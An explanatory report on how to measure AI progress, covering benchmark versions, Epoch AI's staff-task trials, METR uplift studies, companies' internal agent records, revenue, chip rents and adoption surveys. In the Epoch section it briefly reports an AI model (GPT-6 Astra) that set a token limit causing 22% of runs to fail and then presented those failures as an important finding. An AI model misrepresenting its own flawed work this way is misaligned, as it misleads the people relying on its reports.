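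FrontierCode scores depend heavily on which tasks are included. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Subtracting each June score from the November one would suggest that the frontier gained 36 points, gained 15 or lost 3, but none of these differences measures the rate of progress because the benchmark version changed.

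Cognition also uses language models to grade qualities such as readability, so changing the grading model could affect the scores. It reports each model's result at the reasoning effort that scored highest, so its scores mix gains from better models with gains from higher spending. Epoch AI reviewed the version before 2.0 on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

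Early in 2026, Epoch AI published one researcher's attempt to automate his own job, which gave it an even more familiar human standard for judging AI. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that he would rather have rewritten from scratch than edited. He gave a 5% chance that AI would write an article worth publishing from supplied data by the end of the year, and a 50% chance that it would do so by late 2028 or early 2029.

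In October, Epoch AI extended the idea to six models and 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and experiment planning. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the marking criteria, the highest share of any model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the remaining criteria may be the hardest. Epoch would have rejected every work product or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

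In a second round in November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on the ECI.

The gap may be partly luck, because on a set of 11 tasks, two complete successes in place of two complete failures would raise the average by 18 points. Fable 5.2 may also be better at this kind of work. The order is different on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it reports that the model is weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, while Epoch chose tasks that its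 own staff do. Two models with the same average score can perform very differently on a particular employer's work.

Two rounds are also too few to measure the speed of progress reliably. The leading Claude model's score rose from 65% to about 82% in roughly three weeks, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, so an analyst could report very rapid progress or none, depending on the company. Measured by the number of tasks that Epoch could hand over entirely, neither company had made any progress on this set.

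Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making exercise from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps a test difficult but hides progress. If the other 11 tasks averaged 65% and the chart would have scored 100%, keeping it would have raised the average to 68%. Listing the date when AI became good enough for each task would avoid this problem and would not depend on how anyone scored the failures.

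### How repeated trials could give a rate

To produce comparable rates, trials must use the same jobs, standards and spending limits each time, and a baseline that people will still agree to use. METR has tried replacing the group without AI with a group that uses an older model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

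Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. The comparison is also in hours of human work, which mean the same thing at different levels of AI capability. But the pilot covers only one task and compares only two models, and it takes at least three to show whether progress is accelerating.

Suppose that an experimenter repeats the trial every six months and includes the previous frontier model each time. The rate of progress between two models is

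rate = ln(T_old/T_new)/t,

where T_old and T_new are the times people need to reach the same standard with the older and the newer model, and t is the time between the models in years. Successive speed-ups multiply. If people work 1.3 times as fast after one six-month step, a doubled rate in the next step would be a further speed-up of 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7.

Detecting that difference would take a much larger study than the pilot. If people's times on the same job typically vary by a factor of two, measuring one speed-up to within about 20% takes roughly 110 completed jobs with each model, which is barely enough to distinguish a speed-up of 1.3 from one of 1.7. At eight hours a job, each round would take about 1,800 hours of skilled work and cost $90,000 at METR's lower pay rate, or three times that at its higher rate. Companies' records cover far more work, but the jobs in them change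 as users learn what AI can do.

Graded studies could use the same approach at lower cost. In each round, the experimenter would rerun an older model under the new conditions, and the judges would regrade some old work without knowing its age. If their verdicts had changed, the experimenter could correct for the change in standards. The RLI already has the fixed projects and human judges this would require.

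The mix of jobs would still affect the answer. Suppose the jobs take 50 hours of programming and 50 hours of design, and each new model makes programming five times as fast but does not help with design. The first model cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, and the second cuts it to 52, so the speed-up shrinks from 1.67 times to 1.15. An employer who needs both kinds of work really would see progress slow down, even though each model sped up programming by the same factor. The experimenter should therefore report the speed-up for each kind of work as well as for the total.

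Any set of jobs eventually stops being useful. An experimenter could link an old set to a new one by having at least two models complete both before retiring the old set. Statistical agencies do something similar when they update the basket of goods used to measure inflation, pricing the old and new baskets in the same period.

Some of the missing history can still be recovered if the older models are still available. An experimenter could randomly assign people today to a 2023 model, an early reasoning model or a current agent. All the participants would do the same jobs in the same month, so their skills could not change between rounds. But they would bring habits formed on current agents, so they might get less from a 2023 model than its first users did.

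## Records of work delegated to AI inside companies

AI companies record the tasks that their own staff give to AI agents, so they can study far more real work than any trial could cover. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures from such records in autumn 2026. These figures are the closest existing measures of deployed work, but they cover AI research, which is not typical of work at other firms.

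### How OpenAI judges its agents' work

In the method it described in September, OpenAI grouped researchers' tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It treated anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. It counted only tasks whose actual outcome the classifier could find, and left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

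OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*, used an updated version of this method to estimate how often agents finished a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from researchers choosing different tasks for their agents rather than from better models.

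"Without human intervention" is a strict rule. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent, the task does not count as a success, even though the researcher may still save most of a day. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the success rate on those tasks would have been over 70% with some help allowed, compared with 35% without it.

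Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds another margin of error. If the classifier cannot determine the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, a 46% success rate among the rest is compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. Excluding these tasks would not distort the trend if they stayed similar, but classification errors that change over time would distort it. The automated judge of freelance projects scored newer models too generously, and a classifier of research sessions could do the same.

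Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports several possible reasons for the increase, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave. These figures do not give the cost per successful task, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from extra inference compute.

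### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to 13 October. Naam used them to calculate ratios, which imply that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the process from end to end.

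Anthropic measures the share of all its research and development that AI leads, a measure it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone).

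At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. Anthropic calls this "leading" and estimates that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or higher, but none was at AL5.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% can't be compared, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers gave to agents. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, the agents would have finished 23% of all the work.

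The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on the scale's threshold for AI-led work. Suppose AI does 50% of every task at a company in February and 65% in August, and a task counts as AI-led when AI does at least 60% of it. The share of AI-led work rises from 0% to 100%, although AI's contribution grew by only 30%. Publishing the share of work at every level of the scale each time would show how much had been just below the threshold.

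AI's measured share of work also depends on how tasks are weighted. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, which should mean the time a person would need without AI. Suppose a team spends 40 hours on coding and 60 on planning, and AI then takes over the coding, so that people spend only 4 hours on it. AI leads 40% of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but only about 6% (4 of 64 hours) if they are weighted by the hours people now spend. The second figure falls further as AI gets better at coding.

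### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Naam used the companies' records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can handle. He converted the ECI scores of models used inside OpenAI and Google into METR time horizons at 80% success, then compared these with horizons based on the companies' own data. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

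Naam also compared the records with the frontier on 1 September, which he put at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. If the 33-fold ratio uses the same 12 minutes, its benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours. The 33-fold ratio is the fairer comparison because it matches the records to the models that did the work. The ECI's top model on 1 September was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the 133-fold ratio may compare Anthropic's model with work done by OpenAI's.

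OpenAI's two success rates for October give a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each band placed at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in either band, but it is close to Naam's figure.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of 80%. If METR's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, as in the earlier example of its curve, the benchmark figure at 50% would be about 33 hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

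One of three objections Naam considers to his comparison is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate a time horizon. The conversion is rough, but it would have to be off by about 25 ECI points to explain the 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings at the five points per doubling that Epoch AI found. An error of three points, typical for a new model, would change the ratio by a factor of only 1.5. In METR's direct tests, recent models also had time horizons of about a working week, so the long benchmark horizons do not depend on the ECI.

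Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam says he used little of Anthropic's data because the company had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that can't explain a gap between how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks and how they perform at work. It would only mean that OpenAI's and Google's records are a poor guide to what the best models can do. One reason to suspect this is that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work despite a similar ECI score.

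The most serious objection is that some tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it cannot access, or to implement an idea that cannot work. A person would fail too, but the agent's failure still lowers its success rate. METR screens its tasks by having people complete them, while a company's records include whatever somebody asked for.

Impossible tasks have an especially large effect at 80%, because if a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%. The next table shows the curve refitted after removing different shares of impossible tasks from OpenAI's March and October figures, assuming the same share in both months and both bands.

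| Share of tasks nobody could finish | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time | Benchmark horizon (6.6 hours) ÷ October horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 24 |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months | 12 |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months | 5 |

Naam's point about the level of ability still holds. Even if nearly a third of the tasks were impossible, the benchmark horizon would be five times the one in OpenAI's records. Part of the remaining gap comes from the ban on intervention, because a person doing the same job could ask a colleague a question. Part is probably due to a real weakness of benchmarks. METR (2026) observes that benchmark problems in AI research are often unlike work at the frontier. Agents may find good solutions to textbook problems and still be unable to improve methods that experts have already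 refined.

His claim that progress is much slower in real work is weaker. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But in the table, the doubling time ranges from four to 19 months depending on how many tasks were impossible, and nobody has measured that number. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to it. Even with no allowance for impossible tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November update.

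### When people hand over harder tasks

All of these growth rates are valid only if researchers gave agents similar work in March and October, which they probably did not. When a model starts to do an easy kind of task reliably, its users try it on something harder, and the new failures can keep the success rate flat while the amount of useful work grows.

At a hypothetical company, staff give AI agents 100 tasks a month, some of which would take a person one hour and the rest eight.

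| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 80, of which 65% succeed | 20, of which 85% succeed |
| Eight-hour tasks | 20, of which 5% succeed | 80, of which 45% succeed |
| Successful tasks | 52 + 1 = 53 | 17 + 36 = 53 |
| Human hours of successful work | 60 | 305 |

The success rate is 53% in both months, although agents became much better at both kinds of task and did five times as much work. Someone who saw only the success rate would conclude that progress had stopped.

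One remedy is to keep the mix of tasks fixed. The success rate would have risen from 53% to 77% with March's mix, and from 17% to 53% with October's. The second increase is larger because the models improved more on long tasks, which make up most of October's mix. A company could publish both increases or average them, as economists sometimes do with old and new baskets of goods.

Another remedy is to weight each task by the hours a human would need to do it. In March, agents finished 60 of the 240 hours of human work that staff delegated, or 25%. In October, they finished 305 of 660 hours, or 46%. This is better than counting tasks because an eight-hour success counts for more than a one-hour success. It still understates the improvement, because long tasks make up more of October's hours. If we also keep March's mix of task lengths, the rate rises from 25% to 58%.

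The total of successful hours is also useful because it measures how much work AI did. But it can grow without any improvement in the models: if staff delegated twice as many tasks to the same model, the total would double. The success rate on a fixed mix of tasks measures how good AI became at the work.

OpenAI partly solves the problem by using time bands, comparing tasks of two to four hours in March with tasks of similar length in October. But the mix of work within a band may still have changed, which could make the models look better or worse. For example, monitoring had the highest success rate, at 79%, and serving code had the lowest, at 25%. If researchers started with only serving code in a band, and monitoring later made up 39% of it and serving code the rest, the band's success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models, a rise nearly as large as the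 one OpenAI reported.

This is an extreme case because the real mix is much more varied, but monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Researchers also began to delegate higher-level tasks, which would push the success rate down. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by recalculating October's results with March's proportions of each kind of work, if it had enough tasks of each kind in both months.

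Even this would leave out tasks that staff did not delegate. Researchers may have given agents only the two-hour tasks that looked promising in March, but nearly everything by October. The later tasks would then be harder even if their length and subject were the same. Anthropic's index has less of this problem because it starts from everything its staff work on. Its task list comes from a single month, July, so it could also keep the mix of tasks fixed if each new rating uses that list.

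A reader of Redwood Research's blog argues that any measure of AI's share of a company's work has a deeper problem, because having AI changes what work the company does. For example, an agent can watch a training run for eight hours overnight, which nobody would have paid a person to do. Counting those hours as work done by AI raises its share even though the agent replaced no human work. The hours may have some value, but probably less than an engineer's wages for the same time.

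### Why code counts and staff surveys overstate the gains

Companies also report how much code their staff produce with AI. According to an October 2026 Infobae report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

These figures greatly overstate the gain in useful work. Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code. When code takes almost no effort to produce, an engineer may ask for three versions and keep one, or build a tool to use once. OpenAI similarly says that its own counts are easy to gather but have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

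Coding is also only part of the job. If an engineer used to spend 30% of the week writing code and now does it 45 times as fast, the same work still takes 71% as long as before, so the engineer is only 1.4 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would raise this only slightly. A 45-fold increase in coding speed would double an engineer's total output only if coding had filled just over half of the week. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output is also far below 45-fold, at somewhat more than twofold.

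The slow part of the job becomes more important as the rest speeds up. In the example, other work grows from 70% of the engineer's time to 99%. OpenAI expects the same in research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and limit progress. The supply of compute may also limit progress. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but its available compute had also grown, so the increase can't be credited entirely to agents.

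Agents' running time is no better a measure of output. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, but some of that time went to failed attempts. Researchers in the same report complained about "AI slop".

Staff surveys are meant to measure AI's effect on the whole job, but people find that effect hard to estimate. Suppose someone has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them ten times as fast and leaves the others unchanged. The average speed-up per task is 5.5 times, but the ten tasks now take 5.5 hours instead of ten, so the person is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Anyone who answers by thinking about typical tasks, or about the most impressive ones, will give too high a figure. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

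Poor survey methods can also understate AI's contribution. In the Anthropic survey that METR criticised, counting a missing answer as a negative one would have had this effect.

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents, which is a more useful question. The median answer among 101 people was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as the full team without agents, then agents make each person's labour worth about 1.7 times as much. Cotra's formula, with equal weights for labour and experiments, gives a factor of 1.4 from the compute answer. Either factor would make research only 20% to 30% faster. The trade was hypothetical, but these results are much smaller than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

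Even an accurate survey would not show the rate of AI progress. Anthropic once estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger before overall progress doubled, while Redwood Research guessed that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If the true gain was fourfold, as Anthropic's figures suggested, it was about a tenth of the gain needed by Anthropic's estimate and about four-fifths by Redwood's.

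### A measure of deployed work

A better measure would take a fixed sample of an organisation's work and ask what share of it, in human hours, AI can complete to an acceptable standard and at what cost. The details could look like this:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | Hours that a competent employee would need without AI, counted only when the result is acceptable |
| Sample | At least 400 tasks, drawn at random from all the organisation's work, including work that staff did not give to AI |
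| Success rule | The person who needed the work would use it after corrections that take no more than a tenth of the task's human time |
| Cost | Inference, human checking and corrections, including the cost of failed attempts |
| Interval | Every six months, with the previous model run again each time |

The organisation would save each task's files and instructions as they were when the task was first assigned, so that later models could attempt it under the same conditions. It would also have to keep the tasks out of training data. Employees should complete some of the tasks without AI to check the estimated times and find out which tasks are impossible. The method works best for research and programming, and less well for work that is hard to repeat, such as sales calls.

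People should judge the results without knowing which model produced them. An automated classifier could grade most of the sample if people regraded a random part of it each round, along with some work from earlier rounds. The organisation should publish the share of uncertain outcomes. Allowing a few corrections brings the rule closer to how people work, and limiting their number stops a researcher from quietly doing the task and crediting the agent.

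Whether delegating work to AI saves money depends on the cost of each attempt as well as the success rate. Suppose agents attempt ten three-hour tasks and succeed 46% of the time. If each attempt costs $100 in inference and $30 in checking, the total is $1,300 for 13.8 hours of acceptable work, or $94 an hour, which is cheaper than an engineer at $120 an hour. If inference rises to $200 per attempt at the same success rate, the cost is $167 an hour, and the engineer is cheaper. The company should therefore report success both regardless of cost and within a fixed budget per human hour.

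Six months is long enough to detect a change as large as OpenAI's rise of 23 points in seven months. With 400 equally weighted tasks and a success rate near 50%, each result has a margin of error of about five points, and the gain between two rounds has a margin of about seven.

Acceleration is harder to detect, because it is the difference between two gains and needs three rounds. Its margin of error would be about 12 points with 400 separate tasks per round and 6 points with 1,600. Giving every model the same tasks would reduce the noise, since a lucky draw of easy tasks would help them all. Weighting by hours would increase it, because a few long tasks would have a large effect on the result.

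A gain of ten points would mean that AI could do another tenth of this organisation's work, measured in human hours, whether the gain came from larger pretraining runs, longer reasoning or research by AI. The same gain might mean something different at another organisation, so the results should include the mix of tasks and a separate figure for each kind of work.

AI companies already have most of the necessary records, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI has said that companies should be required to publicly track AI's role in research. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as its automation index. Those evaluators could draw the sample and regrade the results themselves, which would matter most if a company's safety rules depended on the answer.

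## Revenue, prices and adoption as measures of progress

AI companies' sales figures cover every paying customer, while their task records cover only their own staff. Sales figures also don't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Revenue is on a ratio scale, since zero means nobody is paying and a dollar is the same unit in 2023 and 2026 apart from inflation. Buyers pay for useful results in every capability regime. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

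### Why money may be the least bad scale

Lewis prefers to measure progress in money because this avoids having to define "capability". The extra amount buyers will pay for a new model shows what the improvement is worth to them, not how much more capable the model is. Anyone can see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but few people could say whether an ECI score of 300 should worry them.

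He has several reservations about economic measures. Like benchmarks, they disagree with one another. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, but any effect on employment is hard to see. Investors may be subsidising prices, or funding customers who then spend the money within the industry. Falling prices can also raise total spending if people respond by using far more AI. And economists have no single correct way to combine changes in price, quantity and quality into one index.

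Subsidised prices are probably not the main reason for Anthropic's growth. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the share of Anthropic's revenue left after paying to run its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026.

Equal dollars are not necessarily equal amounts of progress. As with METR's time horizon, steady exponential growth looks like acceleration unless we compare multiples.

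### Revenue growth since 2024

AI companies usually publicise their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Todd's figures cover the leading AI companies except Google. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The last row of the table updates that total using Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion on 31 October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*) and about $50 billion for OpenAI.

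| Period | Change in run rate | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Todd) | | 3.2 times |
| 2025 (Todd) | | 4.7 times |
| Early 2026 (Todd) | | 8 times |
| January to August 2026 (You and Bye) | $30 billion to $105 billion | About 7.5 times |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $131 billion | About 2.5 times |

Revenue growth sped up sharply in early 2026 and then fell below its 2024 rate. The capability measures show neither change. The ECI frontier stayed close to its trend through September, and METR's November update found no slowdown in the growth of task length.

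The last row covers only about three months, and converting growth over such a short period to a yearly rate magnifies small differences. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and tripling every quarter would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Its run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. Over a year, the August and September pace would multiply revenue by 1.7, and the October pace by nearly 5. In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year, but by the end of October they had reached about two-thirds of that.

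Part of the volatility comes from the formula. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month raises the whole figure. Revenue earned in a quarter is steadier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain the slowdown, at least at Anthropic.

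Different accounting methods can also make revenue appear to change when it hasn't. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, but the company's own method gave $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI. On that basis, the two companies' total in October would have been about $151 billion instead of $131 billion. Anyone who compared September's $70 billion with October's $50 billion would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's sales had fallen sharply.

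### How market share changes the growth rate

Total revenue can grow faster even if no company does. Take two invented firms. One triples its revenue every year, and the other starts much smaller but grows tenfold every year:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion | $270 billion |
| Firm B | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
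| Total | $11 billion | $40 billion | $190 billion | $1,270 billion |
| Growth in the total | | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 6.7 times |

Total growth is the average of the two firms' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. As firm B's share rises from 9% to 53%, the average moves towards firm B's rate of ten. An analyst who saw only the totals would report two accelerations in a row.

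Todd thinks this happened in AI. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. You and Bye use the combined total to factor out Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI. That works for customers who switch between the two, because their spending stays in the total, but it does not remove the effect in the table.

But the shift in share explains little of the jump in early 2026. Anthropic had $9 billion of the $30 billion total at the start of the year. If both companies had kept to their earlier growth rates, the total would have grown at a rate of about 5 times a year in the first quarter. Most of the rise in the growth rate from 4.7 to 8 therefore came from faster growth at Anthropic.

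In the spring, Todd could not tell whether Anthropic would keep growing faster than OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's pace once it had less market share left to win. The third quarter supports the second possibility, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by 50%, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But one quarter is weak evidence, and their growth rates diverged again in October, when Anthropic grew by 14% and OpenAI hardly at all.

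### When sales and capability move apart

Revenue can keep growing after models stop improving. You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, the spread of existing models to new users. Suppose a model becomes good enough for bookkeeping and then never changes, and each quarter a tenth of the firms not yet using it adopt it. After one year 34% of firms use it, and after two years 57%. Growth continues for two years after a single improvement, and it slows even though the model stays the same.

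OpenAI has already had one surge of this kind. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think that coding agents may have produced a similar surge after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. Growth has been slower since the summer, and whether that lasts may depend on later models becoming good enough for other large kinds of work.

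The same release illustrates how revenue can jump without an unusual jump in capability. Opus 4.5 was roughly on trend on METR's chart, yet many programmers changed how they worked. Lewis suggests that earlier models such as Opus 4.1 or o3 may already have been good enough, and that software products and people's habits took time to adapt.

Capability can also improve without raising revenue, because revenue is price multiplied by quantity and competition pushes prices down. If a company sells 100 million tasks at $1 each one year and 600 million at 20 cents each the next, its revenue rises by 20% while its AI does six times as much work. This price drop is realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts had a smaller effect, reducing third-quarter revenue by about $600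 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. That adjustment still leaves out customers who paid the same price for a better model.

A company's revenue can stall even when its model scores well on benchmarks, as OpenAI's did this autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the two highest ECI scores in November, but OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed near $50 billion for two months and ended about 20% below the company's internal target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes a poor reception from early testers and strong competition from Anthropic and Google. One company's flat sales may therefore mean only that customers preferred a rival. OpenAI is also expanding its advertising business, and advertising revenue depends on how many people use ChatGPT as well as on how capable it is.

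Revenue also leaves out any value users get beyond what they pay. If a new model doubles the time that a $20 subscription saves, the subscriber gains but OpenAI still records $20. Competition widens this gap, because users are unlikely to pay a high price when a cheaper model is nearly as good. Todd therefore expects price to understate value more often than overstate it.

Finally, a shortage of chips may explain some of the slowdown in sales, since a company can't sell more AI than its chips can produce. In the spring, Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its growth, because too little computing power was available. In the third quarter, the company bought a lot of computing capacity on short contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term deals.

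### Compute rental prices

That shortage should appear in the price of renting chips. A standard example is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that data centres rent out by the hour. The cost of a given amount of computing has usually fallen by about 30% a year as newer chips come out. Todd reported that the H100's rental price rose 30% in four months, the first sharp increase, and by early July Wiblin put the rise since December at 50%. At the usual rate of decline, the price would have fallen by almost a fifth over those seven months, so it ended up about 85% above its old trend.

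Todd argues that better AI makes each chip more valuable. An H100 rented for around $2 an hour and, he estimates, could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, companies would bid the chip's rent far above $2. Rents should therefore rise when AI's usefulness grows faster than the supply of chips. An H100 is also the same product every year, so its price is easier to compare over time than that of a changing AI model.

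But renters also use chips to train models, often with investors' money, so rents can rise because companies expect future progress. Rents depend just as much on supply, and Wiblin says the number of machines used to make advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. A delay at a factory would push up rents without any change in AI, and many new data centres opening at once could keep rents down even as AI improved.

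The price is hard to measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for an index of actual transactions and $3.53 for the median of 36 advertised rates. The second figure is 29% higher, a difference about as large as the rise that first caught Todd's attention, so only a series that uses the same method throughout can show a change.

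### Surveys of adoption and profit

Surveys cover ordinary businesses, where deployed AI would have its largest economic effect. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

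These figures change slowly partly because the questions have yes-or-no answers. A firm that uses AI to tidy up emails and a firm that has agents do half its programming both count as users. McKinsey's 37% would also stay the same if AI's effect on profits grew tenfold at every one of those companies.

Surveys of AI use can miss large increases in spending by firms that already use it. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold, and the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Many of them could have been small customers a year earlier. If a firm raised its spending from $1,000 to $100,000, Anthropic's revenue from that firm would grow a hundredfold, but a survey of AI use would record no change.

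Adoption shares also have a ceiling and often follow an S-curve, so percentage-point gains in adoption per six months are as hard to compare as benchmark gains.

### How late each series would show a change of regime

Revenue was slow to reflect reasoning models. They appeared in September 2024, but nobody could confirm until the end of 2025 that the growth rate had risen from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025. Part of that rise came from Anthropic's growing share. Chip rents had not risen sharply by then either. Epoch AI's index could in principle have shown a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

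The market reacted much faster to coding agents. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter after Opus 4.5, and rents had clearly risen within about four months. These series seem to respond when a model becomes useful for some large, well-paid kind of work, which can happen midway through a regime and doesn't have to happen when a new one begins.

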